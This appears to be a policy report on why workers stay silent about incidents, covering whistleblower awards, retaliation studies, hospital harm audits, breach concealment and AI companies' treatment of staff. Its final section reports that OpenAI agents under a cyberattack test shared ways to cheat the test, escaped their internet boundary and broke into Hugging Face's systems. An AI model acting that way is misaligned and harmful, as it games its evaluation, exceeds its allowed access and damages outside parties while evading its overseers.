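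The Senate committee that drafted the law wanted to compensate people for the risk of "career suicide" (quoted in Wang, 2026, *SEC Whistleblower Awards in FY 2026 Reach Historic Low in Average Size*). The table's figures for 2023 to 2025 come from Wang, and those for 2026 come from Smoak (2026), *SEC Issues Annual Whistleblower Report for 2026*.

| Fiscal year | Total awarded | Individual awards | Average |
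|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $600 million | 68 | $8.8 million |
| 2024 | $255 million | 47 | $5.4 million |
| 2025 | $60 million | 48 | $1.3 million |
| 2026 | $158 million | 65 | $2.4 million |

Average awards are much larger than what most recipients get. By August 2026, three people had received nearly 90% of the money awarded that fiscal year, and 14 had received less than $500,000 each. In the year's first quarter, the SEC denied all 24 claims it decided, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Denies All Whistleblower Awards in First Quarter of 2026*.

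An award can be added to the model of the engineer's choice. She reports when

**V + a × R > (p_r − p_s) × L**

R is the award and a is her chance of receiving it. I assume that reporting is worth $20,000 to her for its own sake, and I leave the right-hand side at the original $84,000, although telling a regulator is probably riskier than telling her manager. With a possible award of $1 million, she then needs at least a 6.4% chance of getting it. In fiscal 2025 the SEC received about 27,000 tips, of which 12,000 came from just two people. Excluding those 12,000, it made about one award for every 310 tips. That ratio is only a rough guide to her chances, because awards often relate to tips from earlier years and a good tip is far more likely to earn an award than a vague one. An engineer who has the logs might well have a 6.4% chance, but someone with only a suspicion probably would not.

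### How often whistleblowers suffer for it

One often-quoted figure is that 82% of employees who expose corporate fraud suffer at work. It comes from Dyck and colleagues, who studied frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 27 of the frauds, and ten of these employees hid their identity. Of the 17 whom the researchers could name, 14 (82%) lost their jobs, quit under duress or had their responsibilities significantly altered. In an earlier draft, which Fulcrum Inquiry (2007) quotes, the researchers wrote that the whistleblowers "alleged" this treatment, so some employers might have disputed it.

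A much larger study found almost the same rate of retaliation. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) traced up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act. By the employees' own account, companies fired more than a third of them and harassed, threatened or demoted many others. The employees reported no retaliation in only 21% of cases.

Retaliation was somewhat less common in the 30 famous cases in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office*. Whistleblowing harmed careers in 43 to 57% of cases, helped them in 17 to 30% and made little or no difference in the rest. The lower figure in each range counts only clear cases, and the higher figure includes unclear ones. Four of the 30 people received death threats.

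Surveys of ordinary workers show a far lower rate of retaliation. The CFA Institute cites a 2011 survey in which 45% of American workers had seen wrongdoing and 65% of those had reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they had experienced retaliation.

| Group | Share who suffered retaliation |
|---|---|
| 17 named employees who exposed large frauds | 82% |
| Employees who sued under the False Claims Act | About 79% |
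| 30 famous whistleblowers | 57–67% |
| Ordinary workers who reported wrongdoing | 22% |

These figures don't measure the risk a typical employee would face, because they leave out everyone who stayed silent. Those people may have kept quiet because they worked for the most vindictive managers. Dyck and colleagues warn that studying only those who spoke up therefore makes whistleblowing look less harmful to the whistleblower than it would be on average. Cases that reach the courts or the newspapers create the opposite bias, because they rarely involve employees whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem.

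An invented example shows how large the two biases can be. Suppose 100 employees discover wrongdoing. Sixty have fair managers, who punish 10% of the people who report, and 40 have vindictive managers, who punish 80%. If everyone reported, 38% would suffer retaliation. But suppose all 60 employees with fair managers report, and only 10 of the others dare to. A survey of those 70 would find a retaliation rate of 20%. If newspapers covered only the 10 with vindictive managers, a study of famous cases would find a rate of 80%.

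*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office* tried to reduce the problem by recording what it could about colleagues who had kept quiet, but it drew all its cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose tips had succeeded. Its figures may be a fair guide to what the engineer could expect if her company ignored her and she went public.

Dey and colleagues also found less long-term damage to whistleblowers than the famous cases suggest. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found a new job in about a year, and 52% of the new jobs were as good as the old ones or better. The researchers estimated income from the median income of each person's neighbourhood, a method that would miss lost income for anyone who didn't move. By this measure, whistleblowers' income was about 7 to 9% lower than that of similar colleagues, or $5,500 to $6,500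 a year, up to ten years after the lawsuit.

The same study put the expected award at about $140,000, which would cover a loss of $6,500 a year for more than 21 years. Many people would get less than this average, since a failed suit pays nothing. The award might also cover fewer years of losses in AI. In the networking-site group, 42% of the whistleblowers had moved to a different industry by their most recent job, and an engineer who trains AI models for a very high salary could lose much more than $6,500 a year by making that move.

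### What happened when speaking up became safer

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits, which make losing a job less costly and so lower L in the model. After the increases, workers filed more safety complaints with the regulator, which found more violations and imposed more penalties. The rise in violations suggests that the additional complaints were not simply baseless. The effect was concentrated in companies where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations, as one would expect if fear had kept people quiet.

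*The effects of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, a research summary, estimated that a law that completely prevented whistleblowers from losing their jobs would increase complaints by 36.9%. By that estimate, fear of dismissal was preventing about 27% of the complaints that workers would have made under such a law. This is one of the few estimates of how many reports career fear suppresses, but it extrapolates from a partial reduction in the cost of dismissal to a complete one, and it leaves out fear of a bad reputation or a missed promotion. Many hazards would still go unreported for other reasons. A rise in unemployment benefits would also make little difference to an AI engineer who stood to lose $400,000.

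Johnson and colleagues measured injuries rather than complaints. American employers can normally dismiss a worker for any lawful reason or none, but state courts created an exception for dismissals that violate public policy. In 1973 a court ruling extended it to workers who claimed compensation for an injury, and in 1981 another extended it to whistleblowers. One state had the exception in 1970, 15 had it by 1980 and 42 by 1990. Judges can create an exception only when a suitable case reaches them, so the timing probably had little to do with local safety trends. The researchers could therefore compare states that had adopted the exception with states that had not yet adopted it.

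Serious injuries fell by 11 to 13% after a state adopted the exception. The improvement was clear by the following year and lasted at least five years. The main measure was the number of OSHA inspections that followed a death or the hospitalisation of three or more workers. This is unusually good evidence because deaths are much harder for employers to hide than sprained backs. Compliance with safety rules also improved, and injuries fell more at unionised workplaces, where workers had more help in using their rights.

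Whistleblower statutes passed by state legislatures had weaker and less consistent effects than the court-made exception. The exception let workers win punitive damages, which go beyond their own losses, but few of the statutes did. Injuries fell more in states whose statutes carried heavier penalties, so a ban on retaliation seems to need a penalty large enough for employers to notice. The exception also protected injured workers who claimed compensation, so the study cannot separate the effect of whistleblowing from that of easier claims.

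Bozos, in *Safe to Talk, Safe to Work*, found a similar pattern for laws that protect people against lawsuits meant to silence them. After a state adopted such a law, a company's workplaces there had fewer injuries than its workplaces in states without one. Because the study compared sites within the same company, differences in how well companies are run are less likely to explain the result.

### Whether money brings better information

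Awards could attract people with weak or invented claims. Two people sent the SEC 12,000 tips in fiscal 2025 and more than 14,000 the year before. That many tips could easily overwhelm a small AI regulator, although tips from two prolific senders are fairly easy to filter out. The SEC can also bar anyone who makes three or more frivolous award claims from the programme, and it barred five people in fiscal 2025.

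Larger awards do not seem to make the average tip worse. Dey and colleagues studied three appeals court decisions that increased what whistleblowers could gain under the False Claims Act in only some parts of the country. In the affected courts, whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits. The Justice Department spent 36.5% longer investigating the average case and joined a slightly larger share of the suits. The share that settled rose by about 3%. If the additional suits were mostly worthless, we would expect the department to have rejected more of them, and sooner.

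Dyck and colleagues compared health care with other industries. Whistleblowers in health care can often sue under the False Claims Act because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% elsewhere, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for regulation and the number of management layers in each industry's companies. But there were only 27 employee cases in total, so a few different outcomes would have changed these percentages noticeably. Health care also had a lower share of frivolous suits.

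Another worry is that paying whistleblowers may weaken their wish to do the right thing. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office*, at least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and only 27% had a financial motive. The paper notes that experiments have had mixed results on whether money displaces moral motives, but still recommends awards. The court decisions that Dey and colleagues studied don't settle the question, because they increased an existing award. Moral motives might weaken more when a government first offers money for something people used to do without it. The health care comparison is more relevant to that concern, and suggests that awards attract more whistleblowers than they deter.

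Employees might also go straight to the regulator with a problem that their manager could have fixed quickly. That would be a loss, because companies that receive many internal reports seem to do better. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million such reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies and found that companies with more reports later faced fewer fines and major lawsuits. The two researchers describe an earlier version of the study in *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018). In that version, a company that used its system substantially more than average (by one standard deviation) had 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits over the next three years and paid 20.4% less in settlements.

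This is weaker evidence than the studies of benefits and dismissal laws, because well-run companies may both encourage reports and avoid lawsuits. It also relies on data from NAVEX, which sells reporting systems, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Still, as with Edmondson's hospital units, a large number of reports at these companies may not be a sign of trouble.

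Awards do not appear to discourage internal reporting. After the court decisions, the share of False Claims Act whistleblowers who had first reported inside their company did not fall. The SEC can also increase an award for someone who used the company's own reporting system. In the lawsuits that Dey and colleagues examined, most companies had ignored the employee's internal complaint, and only 6% had opened an investigation. These lawsuits overrepresent companies that handled complaints badly, because employees whose companies fixed the problem had less reason to sue.

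Because the award is a percentage of the sanction, an employee might gain by waiting while the harm grows. The SEC can reduce an award for unreasonable delay, and did so eight times in fiscal 2025. For AI incidents, a firm reporting deadline would be safer, since another patient could end up in hospital while an employee waits for a larger fine.

### Protection that arrives too late

A right to reinstatement doesn't provide a fired whistleblower with income while the case is pending. In 2020, OSHA resolved just 2% of workers' Covid-related retaliation complaints in six months, and dismissed or closed 54% without investigating, according to NELP's *OSHA Must Protect COVID Whistleblowers Who File Retaliation Complaints*. NELP campaigns for workers, and a pandemic would strain any agency, but an employee deciding whether to speak up could reasonably conclude that help would come late or never.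 Awards can be even slower. Dyck and colleagues found three whistleblowers who received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million under the False Claims Act, in cases that took five to ten years.

Critics of legal protection can also point out that employees exposed 18% of the frauds in the sample before Sarbanes-Oxley and 13% after it. Dyck and colleagues suggest that protecting a whistleblower's current job does little to prevent ostracism or missed promotions, and doesn't help if the company goes bankrupt when the fraud comes out.

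That fall is weaker evidence than it looks. Auditors' share of the cases rose from 6% to 24% over the same period, which would have reduced everyone else's share even if just as many employees had spoken up. For example, if employees exposed 18 of 100 cases and auditors exposed 6, another 24 cases exposed by auditors would reduce the employees' share to 14.5%. So most of the decline could have happened even if no employee had become less willing to report.

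Several newer laws partly remedy the delay by letting OSHA order an employer to take a worker back while the case continues. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, wants OSHA to have the same power in cases brought by workers who report dangers in the workplace. Returning to a manager who has just fired them is likely to be unpleasant, but workers would keep receiving a salary. Unemployment benefits may have had such a clear effect on complaints because they begin soon after a worker loses a job and don't depend on winning a retaliation case.

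Protections and awards can also persuade employees to report only if employees know about them. *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* (Heese and Leonelli, 2025) notes that employees often haven't heard of whistleblower programmes, or doubt that the regulator will investigate.

### When there is no fine to share

A whistleblower whose award is a percentage of a fine receives nothing if there is no fine. In fiscal 2025, one SEC whistleblower helped investigators understand complicated transactions and identify key witnesses, but received nothing at first because the agency had not yet collected any money. Awards also depend on how active the regulator is. In fiscal 2026, the SEC's enforcement actions fell to 348 and the money it obtained fell to about $1.1 billion, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). An employee may therefore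 receive less for reporting a serious violation in a year with little enforcement than for reporting a smaller one in a busy year.

The problem is worse for AI incidents, because many break no law. The prescription agent might have renewed 41 cancelled prescriptions even though the company had tested the update as the law required. The engineer's warning could save lives, but a regulator would have no fine to share with her. If the company had told investors that its agent never renews a cancelled prescription, the SEC might pay her for exposing the false statement, but not for reporting that a patient was hospitalized. She would usually earn nothing for reporting a near miss, though near misses are often the least harmful way to learn about a failure.

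Combining awards with compulsory disclosure would help. If the law required companies to report incidents, hiding one would be an offence even when the incident itself was not, and the whistleblower could receive a share of the fine. A government could also pay a fixed sum for a useful warning, whether or not anyone had broken the law, much as companies pay bug bounties for security flaws. The studies of awards did not test such a scheme, and someone would have to judge which warnings deserved payment.

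Retaliation bans can have the same gap as awards. Many protect employees who reasonably believe their employer has broken the law, so someone who reports a lawful but dangerous product may have no protection. Some new AI laws also protect employees who report dangers.

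## The case that other causes of silence matter more than fear

A just culture, a penalty for concealment and a whistleblower award can all influence someone deciding whether to report an incident. Sceptics reply that most unreported incidents never reach that decision, because nobody notices them or the person who does thinks they are normal. Other people mean to file a report but run out of time, or have filed several before and never heard what became of them. Greater job security would not change what any of these people do.

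On this view, the engineer in the prescription case is unusual because she spotted the pattern. Forty-one wrong renewals among thousands of correct ones are easy to miss. A pharmacist who caught one might correct it and never think of it as an AI incident.

Sceptics also argue that companies have their own reasons for staying silent, which would remain even if employees' jobs were secure. If the sceptics are right, clearer definitions, shorter reporting forms and better monitoring would uncover more incidents than protecting staff would, and companies should face the pressure to disclose.

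### What hospital audits found

Audits test this better than surveys because auditors look for harmful events themselves and then check which ones the organisation recorded. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has done this twice for patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Its *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) covers 302 events in which physicians found that medical care had harmed patients who left hospital in October 2008. The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether staff had reported each event, and got answers for 293.

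Staff had reported 40 of the 293 events (14%), although all 189 hospitals had a reporting system. They had reported only 2 of the 18 events that left a patient dead or permanently disabled. The unreported events included four deaths from bleeding after patients received blood-thinning drugs.

Hospital administrators thought that 62% of all the events went unreported because staff did not consider them reportable. For example, there was no obvious error, or the harm was minor or a known side effect. The other unreported events, 25% of the total, were of a kind that staff commonly reported. The administrators suspected that staff had lacked time to report these or assumed a colleague would, and they did not cite fear as a reason for either group.

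Staff reported every fall in the sample but only 1 of 17 catheter-related events, such as infections. Fear can't easily explain that difference, since staff presumably answered to much the same managers in both cases. Falls are sudden and visible, and hospitals often concentrate their safety work on them.

The explanations are still managers' guesses about other people's motives, made about two years after the event. A nurse who kept quiet out of fear of her manager probably wouldn't tell the manager that.

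The 62% also makes willingness to report look less important than it was. HHS OIG calculated that the capture rate would have risen from 14% to 38% if staff had reported all the events of a familiar kind. So if the administrators were right, staff recognised about 38% of the events as reportable and reported about 37% of those (14 ÷ 38). If training had taught staff to recognise every event, but they had still reported only 37% of what they recognised, the capture rate would have been 37%. Better recognition alone would therefore have helped about as much as greater willingness alone. Willingness here includes time and habit as well as fear, so the calculation does not show how much fear contributed.

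HHS OIG's July 2025 follow-up audit, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, seems to show great progress. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, inspectors identified harm to patients who left hospital in October 2018, then surveyed the hospitals in 2023. They received answers from 154 hospitals about 266 events. The hospitals had failed to capture 49% of these events, compared with 86% in the earlier audit.

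The real improvement is probably smaller. The inspectors could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16% of the events, so the confirmed capture rate was 35%, or 94 events. They also counted events that appeared in any of a hospital's surveillance systems, whereas the 2012 audit counted only incident reports. Reviews of medical records flagged 54% of the captured events, and real-time monitoring of patients flagged 40%. Monitoring finds an event whether the staff were frightened, busy or unaware of it, so many of these events may have come to light without anyone deciding to speak up, which supports the sceptics' case.

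Hospitals again mostly said that staff had not recognised the events they missed. According to TechTarget, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm, and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's existing illness. Another 16% were of a kind that hospitals did not normally record. The hospitals thought their systems should have captured only 8%. If those answers are right, fear could explain few of the missed events. But the hospitals were explaining events from five years earlier, and whoever filled in the survey may never have met the nurse involved.

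Mark Graban, a consultant who writes about silence at work, thinks the audit points to futility more than fear. In Lean Blog's *Hospitals Still Miss Half of Patient Harm Events* (2026), he notes that hospitals did little with the events they captured. Of the 48 for which the inspectors had enough information, hospitals investigated 17 and made improvements after 11. Staff who see that could well stop reporting. But the most common reason for missing an event was that staff did not think of it as harm. Nurses who regard a bad reaction to a drug as a normal side effect might not report it even if they expected the hospital to act on reports.

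### What staff say stops them

Surveys ask staff directly why they didn't report incidents, but the results are biased towards fear. Staff can't explain why they failed to report something they never noticed, so surveys leave out many of the unreported incidents that the audits found.

Fear came near the bottom of the list of barriers in the survey that best supports the sceptics. In *Attitudes and barriers to incident reporting*, Evans, Berry and colleagues (2006) asked 186 doctors and 587 nurses in six South Australian hospitals about 19 possible barriers. More than half of each group agreed that they never got feedback on what happened after a report, but only 8.3% of doctors and 18.1% of nurses said they worried about disciplinary action. Only 43% of doctors knew how to get hold of the reporting form.

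Fear may have played a larger part than those two figures suggest. About 30% of nurses were not confident that the form would stay anonymous, and 34% wondered who else would see what they wrote. The lack of feedback may also have mattered less than its top ranking suggests, because people can agree that they never get feedback even if that isn't why they kept quiet. Fewer than 30% of either group agreed that reporting was unlikely to change the system.

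Staff who reported to this system also had legal immunity, so advocates of blame-free reporting can argue that fear was low because the protection worked. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether immunity reduced the fear or there had never been much of it.

Other surveys rank the reasons very differently. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* covered about 5,800 trainee doctors, and *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses* asked 308 nurses about statements much like those in the Australian survey. *Underreporting of blood and body fluid exposures among nurses* surveyed 232 nurses who had not reported their own exposure to patients' blood or other body fluids. The table shows the share of each group that agreed with each reason. For the last group, it counts only nurses who chose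 "very much" or "extremely", and "fear" refers to fear of an effect on their appraisal, contract or promotion.

| Group | Fear of punishment or career harm | No feedback | Takes too long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, South Australia | 8% | 58% | 54% |
| Nurses, South Australia | 18% | 62% | 44% |
| Trainee doctors, Japan | 6% | 10% | 45% |
| 308 nurses | 59% | 47% | – |
| Nurses exposed to blood or other fluids | 42% | – | 38% |

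Differences between workplaces probably explain some of this variation, and question wording probably explains some of the rest. In the survey on blood exposures, 44.8% of the nurses strongly feared that others would blame them or judge them careless. When the researchers asked for the single most important reason, only 12.5% chose blame, and slightly more (13.8%) chose a process that was too long or complicated. Answers from the same 232 nurses could therefore support a claim that nearly half were afraid of blame or a claim that paperwork was the leading cause of silence. The nurses' preferred remedies slightly favour the fear explanation, with 59.1% wanting an explicit no-blame policy, the most popular choice, and 55.2% wanting feedback.

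Reviews usually identify fear as the main barrier to reporting. *Common Barriers to Reporting Medical Errors* (Aljabari and Kadhim, 2021) found that fear of consequences was a significant barrier in 19 of 30 studies, lack of feedback in eight and lack of time in five. AONL's *Nurses fearing retaliation don’t report medication errors, near misses* describes a review of 42 studies, which found that the expected reaction of superiors, colleagues and patients was the main influence on whether nurses reported. *Barriers to Incident Reporting among Nurses* also found that fear was the most cited barrier, but it included only five studies.

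These reviews are good evidence that fear is widespread, but they do not show that it causes most of the silence. Aljabari and Kadhim counted studies, so a barrier that stopped 5% of the staff in 19 hospitals would rank above one that stopped 60% of the staff in eight. Nurses took part in 26 of the 30 studies and doctors in far fewer. In the Australian survey, doctors feared discipline less than nurses did. By Aljabari and Kadhim's table, fear was among the main barriers in three of the eight American studies and 16 of the 22 from elsewhere. Two of the American studies seem to have used the same data on 5,339 pharmacists.

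Lack of time and fear often affect the same people. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* describes focus groups with 52 staff at an English mental health trust. Staff named time as the biggest barrier, but many also believed that incident reports were mainly meant to establish whom to blame. In *Beyond Blame*, British specialist doctors said that blame discouraged reporting, but they also commonly accepted errors as inevitable. A doctor who sees errors as inevitable has little reason to report them, even to a sympathetic manager.

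A lack of time may also keep people from reporting even after fear eases. *Learning in radiation oncology* surveyed radiotherapy staff in 2019 and 2021, before and after a new reporting system was introduced. Nearly every barrier to reporting became less common, and radiation therapists grew less afraid of punishment, but the complaint that reporting took too long rose slightly, from 31% to 35%.

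### When the organisation knows and stays silent

A hospital can record an incident and still not report it to anyone outside. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) followed up the 94 events from the second audit that hospitals had captured. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and the hospitals reported five. Of the eight that state rules required them to report, they reported one. Of the seven they did not report, two caused permanent harm and two contributed to a patient's death.

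In the first sample, hospitals reported to states only 3 of the 35 events that state rules covered. The inspectors concluded that hospitals had probably failed to identify the other events, rather than neglected to report known ones, according to *Few adverse events reported to state systems*. That does not explain the ten unreported events in the later sample, because the hospitals had already recorded them.

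The inspectors thought confusion over the rules had probably contributed. One hospital did not report an infection because it believed the patient had arrived with it, but the inspectors' physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. This may have been an honest mistake, but it also favored the hospital, which is not to blame for an infection that a patient brings in. The audit can't show whether anyone in the hospital noticed that advantage.

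Confusion is a weaker explanation when the harm is obvious. A September 2025 audit listed on HHS OIG's *Adverse Events* page found that nursing homes had failed to report 43% of falls that caused major injury and put a resident in hospital. Staff could hardly have overlooked these falls. The failures could reflect an institution protecting itself or staff who were frightened or overworked, and an outsider can't tell which from the missing reports alone.

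### Security staff who are told to keep quiet

Cybersecurity surveys come closer to showing that the organisation itself wants silence. The best known are by Bitdefender, which sells security software and so benefits when companies worry about breaches. Bitdefender has asked security and IT staff whether anyone had told them to keep a breach confidential when they should have reported it.

| Survey | Told to keep a breach quiet | Share of whom |
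|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42% | Everyone surveyed, more than 400 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees |
| 2025 | 58% | "Respondents" to a survey of 1,200 people |
| 2026 | 55% | Only people whose organisation had a breach or incident in the past year, about half of 1,200 |

The groups behind these figures are too different to support the claim in *Why Are So Many Security Professionals Keeping Breaches Quiet?* (Sussman, 2026) that the trend has reached a plateau. If nobody outside the smaller group in 2026 had received such an instruction, the 55% would be about 28% of everyone surveyed, and the data would suggest a steep fall since 2023.

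The countries surveyed also changed. The 2023 survey included Spain, where 34.8% had received such an instruction, according to Security Magazine's *Over 40% of cybersecurity teams told to keep breaches confidential* (2023). Bitdefender's *The Cost of Silence* reports that the 2025 survey replaced Spain with Singapore, where the figure was 76%. If each country counted equally, that swap alone would add about 7 points to the average, out of a rise of 16. The average for the five countries in both surveys rose from about 43% to 54%, so the swap does not explain all of the increase. In the United States, the figure rose only slightly, from 71% to 74%.

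These numbers are large even without a trend, but they aren't evidence of career fear, because an employer who orders staff to hide a breach is usually protecting the company. Sussman suggests several motives, based on the views of Bitdefender's own experts. Companies may expect disclosure to cost more in fines and lost customers than silence would, and some attackers now offer to keep the breach secret in return for payment, so a company can have reason to stay silent even if nobody there fears for their job.

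Fear may still explain why staff obey orders to stay silent. A security chief who refuses such an order from the chief executive risks their job, and the chief executive may have given the order to protect their own job. The surveys did not cover these motives. In 2025, 69% of top executives had received such an instruction, compared with 46% of mid-level managers, perhaps because executives are more often involved in deciding whether to disclose.

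In 2023, 42% of respondents had been told to stay silent about a breach, but only 30% said they had kept one confidential. So at least 12% were told to stay silent and, by their own account, never did. Some of the instructions may also have been lawful, since respondents judged for themselves whether a breach was reportable.

VikingCloud, another security company, surveyed security leaders in 2025 about incidents they themselves chose not to report. SC Media's *Survey finds half of cyber leaders withhold breach reports* reports that nearly half had withheld a material incident from their board or executives in the past year. Forty percent cited fear of a punitive response, and 44% cited worries about financial or reputational fallout.

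This is much better evidence of career fear than Bitdefender's, since these leaders hid incidents from the people who could fire them. But it is unclear whether the 40% is a share of all the leaders surveyed or only of those who withheld something. If the latter, about one leader in five withheld an incident and gave fear as a reason. Lawyers quoted in the coverage also objected that the survey was narrow in scope and did not give the companies' sizes. Some of the 44% may also have feared for their careers, because "reputational fallout" could mean damage to the company's reputation or to the leader's own.

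Office workers gave a similar mix of reasons in a survey by Cohesity, which also sells data security. ITPro's *‘The worst thing an employee could do’* reports that 39% of 4,500 workers would not tell their security team if they thought they had been hit by a cyberattack. Seventeen percent did not want people to think it was their fault, and the same share worried about getting into trouble. One in eight feared causing an unnecessary fuss, and 11% would try to fix the problem themselves. The question was hypothetical, so workers might be more or less willing to report a real attack than they expected.

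### Why people's own explanations can mislead

People who hide an incident out of fear also have reason to hide the fear when surveyed. Admitting it can be embarrassing, especially for a senior doctor or a security chief, and may feel risky if the employer handed out the questionnaire. Evans and colleagues kept their survey anonymous but still suspected that some staff had given socially acceptable answers because they feared being identified.

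People can exaggerate fear too. A nurse who couldn't be bothered with the form may say instead that management would have punished her, which puts the responsibility on management rather than on her. Researchers can't tell from surveys which of these biases is larger, and the answer may differ between workplaces.

The answer "nothing would change" is especially hard to interpret and may simply come from experience. A midwife in *Beyond the report*, an interview study of maternity services, had often added recommendations to her incident reports but said, "I don’t ever recall getting any response back from that". The Japanese survey fits this pattern, since 8.3% of trainees who had filed a report expected no improvement, compared with 5.2% of those who had not.

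In other cases, a sense of futility may have begun as fear. Suppose a manager gave a nurse a poor appraisal after she reported an overdose. Five years later, nobody on the ward files reports, and new staff learn from their colleagues that there is no point. On a survey, they would honestly tick "nothing would change", although the silence began with retaliation. A new reporting form would do little for that ward, and a promise of protection might not help much either until staff saw someone report an error without suffering for it.

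Fear can affect what people recognise as an incident. A doctor who would have to answer for an error has a reason to call it a complication, and may sincerely believe it was one. Some of the events that hospitals did not regard as harm may have been misclassified in this way. Nobody has measured how many, so the possibility weakens the sceptics' case but does not refute it.

The studies of unemployment benefits and dismissal laws avoid some of these problems because they measured what people did when the consequences of reporting changed. Their results are hard to reconcile with the view that fear hardly matters. But the studies concern workers who already knew about a hazard, so they don't address the sceptics' point about unnoticed incidents.

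### How much of the silence comes from fear

In American hospitals, fear probably explains a minority of unreported harm. If the administrators in the 2012 audit were right about which events staff failed to recognise, fear could explain at most the familiar events that staff did not report, about 29% of the unreported total (25 ÷ 86). Lack of time and forgetfulness must explain some of those. Fear's share would be higher if it also affected what staff recognised. Fear is clearly more important among incidents that staff recognise, but the surveys differ too much to support a single figure.

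Nobody knows how many cybersecurity breaches companies hide, so nobody can calculate what share are hidden because of career fear. Career fear seems to be a common reason for hiding incidents from executives and boards. Orders from superiors and the company's own interests may matter more in keeping breaches from the public, though fear could help enforce those orders.

The estimate based on unemployment benefits is that fear of dismissal holds back about 27% of complaints to workplace safety regulators. This is close to the 29% for hospitals, but the two figures should not be averaged or treated as confirming each other, because the 27% is an estimate of the complaints missing because of fear, while the 29% is an upper limit on fear's share of unreported harm.

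AI has no equivalent of the hospital audits, and developers can fail to notice what their own systems have done. To apply a percentage from medicine to AI, we would have to assume that AI staff recognise incidents about as often as nurses do. An engineer may have detailed logs that a nurse lacks, but no agreed standard for which entries count as an incident.

A single percentage would mislead even within one company, because causes overlap. Suppose staff fail to report 100 incidents. Fear alone holds back 30 reports, a long form alone holds back another 30, and the other 40 would come in only if the company dealt with both. A company that removes the fear first gains 30 reports and may conclude that fear was a minor problem. If it had shortened the form first, removing the fear would have brought in 70.

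## What AI companies have disclosed and how they have treated staff who spoke

Nobody has audited an AI company the way inspectors audited American hospitals, but in 2026 outsiders learned a good deal about several incidents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and less about others at its rival Anthropic. For some of these incidents, we can roughly compare when the company knew with when it told the public. OpenAI also dismissed three safety researchers that autumn. Whatever the reason, its remaining staff could reasonably take the dismissals as a warning. The record suggests that staff at AI companies have some reason for fear, but that other causes better explain most of the late disclosures.

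### What staff could expect before 2026

Until 2024, OpenAI pressed departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise the company. *Whistleblower protections for AI employees* (Wilson, Gibson and colleagues, 2025) reports that employees felt they had to sign to keep shares they had already earned. In the model of the engineer's choice, such an agreement raises L, the loss from punishment. It also keeps the threat in place after she resigns, when a manager can no longer give her a poor rating.

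In July 2024, OpenAI employees alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's agreements made staff waive whistleblower awards and get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities. The SEC had not resolved the complaint by June 2025. By then, OpenAI had removed the non-disparagement agreements and stated that it does not prohibit disclosures to law enforcement. Wilson and colleagues point out that this statement may not be a promise not to punish staff who make such disclosures.

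OpenAI also fired two researchers in 2024 for allegedly leaking information. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on one. The Information reported that it was not clear what they had leaked. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in a failed attempt to remove the chief executive, Sam Altman. Company politics might therefore explain his dismissal just as well as a leak or his views on safety. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* likewise places the dismissals after an internal power struggle. Colleagues would have learned very little from the case about what they could safely tell outsiders.

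That June, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn". They wrote that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone outside the companies. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws cover illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them came from legal ones. They added, "Some of us reasonably fear various forms of retaliation".

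There is little survey evidence on how common this fear is. Wilson and colleagues describe an anonymous survey in which some AI employees feared retaliation or did not know where to report a concern, but the paper gives no percentages. One respondent expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another had never heard of any government channel and believed that using one would breach a confidentiality agreement. The paper comes from organisations that campaign for whistleblower protection and that chose which answers to quote. The answers still show that, as in the hospital surveys, at least some staff avoided official channels partly out of fear and partly because they did not know where to report.

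### How OpenAI learned of the attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that do long tasks on their own, attacked the company for about two and a half days. OpenAI had been testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents used a file-sharing service to swap ways of cheating on the test and reaching the internet, which they were not supposed to do. They then broke into Hugging Face's systems.

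OpenAI says it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told the company. A letter to Altman from Representative Casar's office (2026) also states that OpenAI failed to detect the attack for several days. If nobody at OpenAI had noticed the attack, career fear cannot have delayed a report of it during that time.

But there had been warnings, according to a follow-up letter from Representative Casar's office that summarises what investigators later found. Agents first got past OpenAI's internet boundary in late May. The company's security systems flagged suspicious activity on June 27 and July 5, but the tests continued both times. It isn't clear who saw those flags or why nobody stopped the tests. Staff may have thought the activity harmless, much as a doctor may call an error a complication. They may also have been reluctant to halt important work over an alert that could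 be false, which is closer to career fear.

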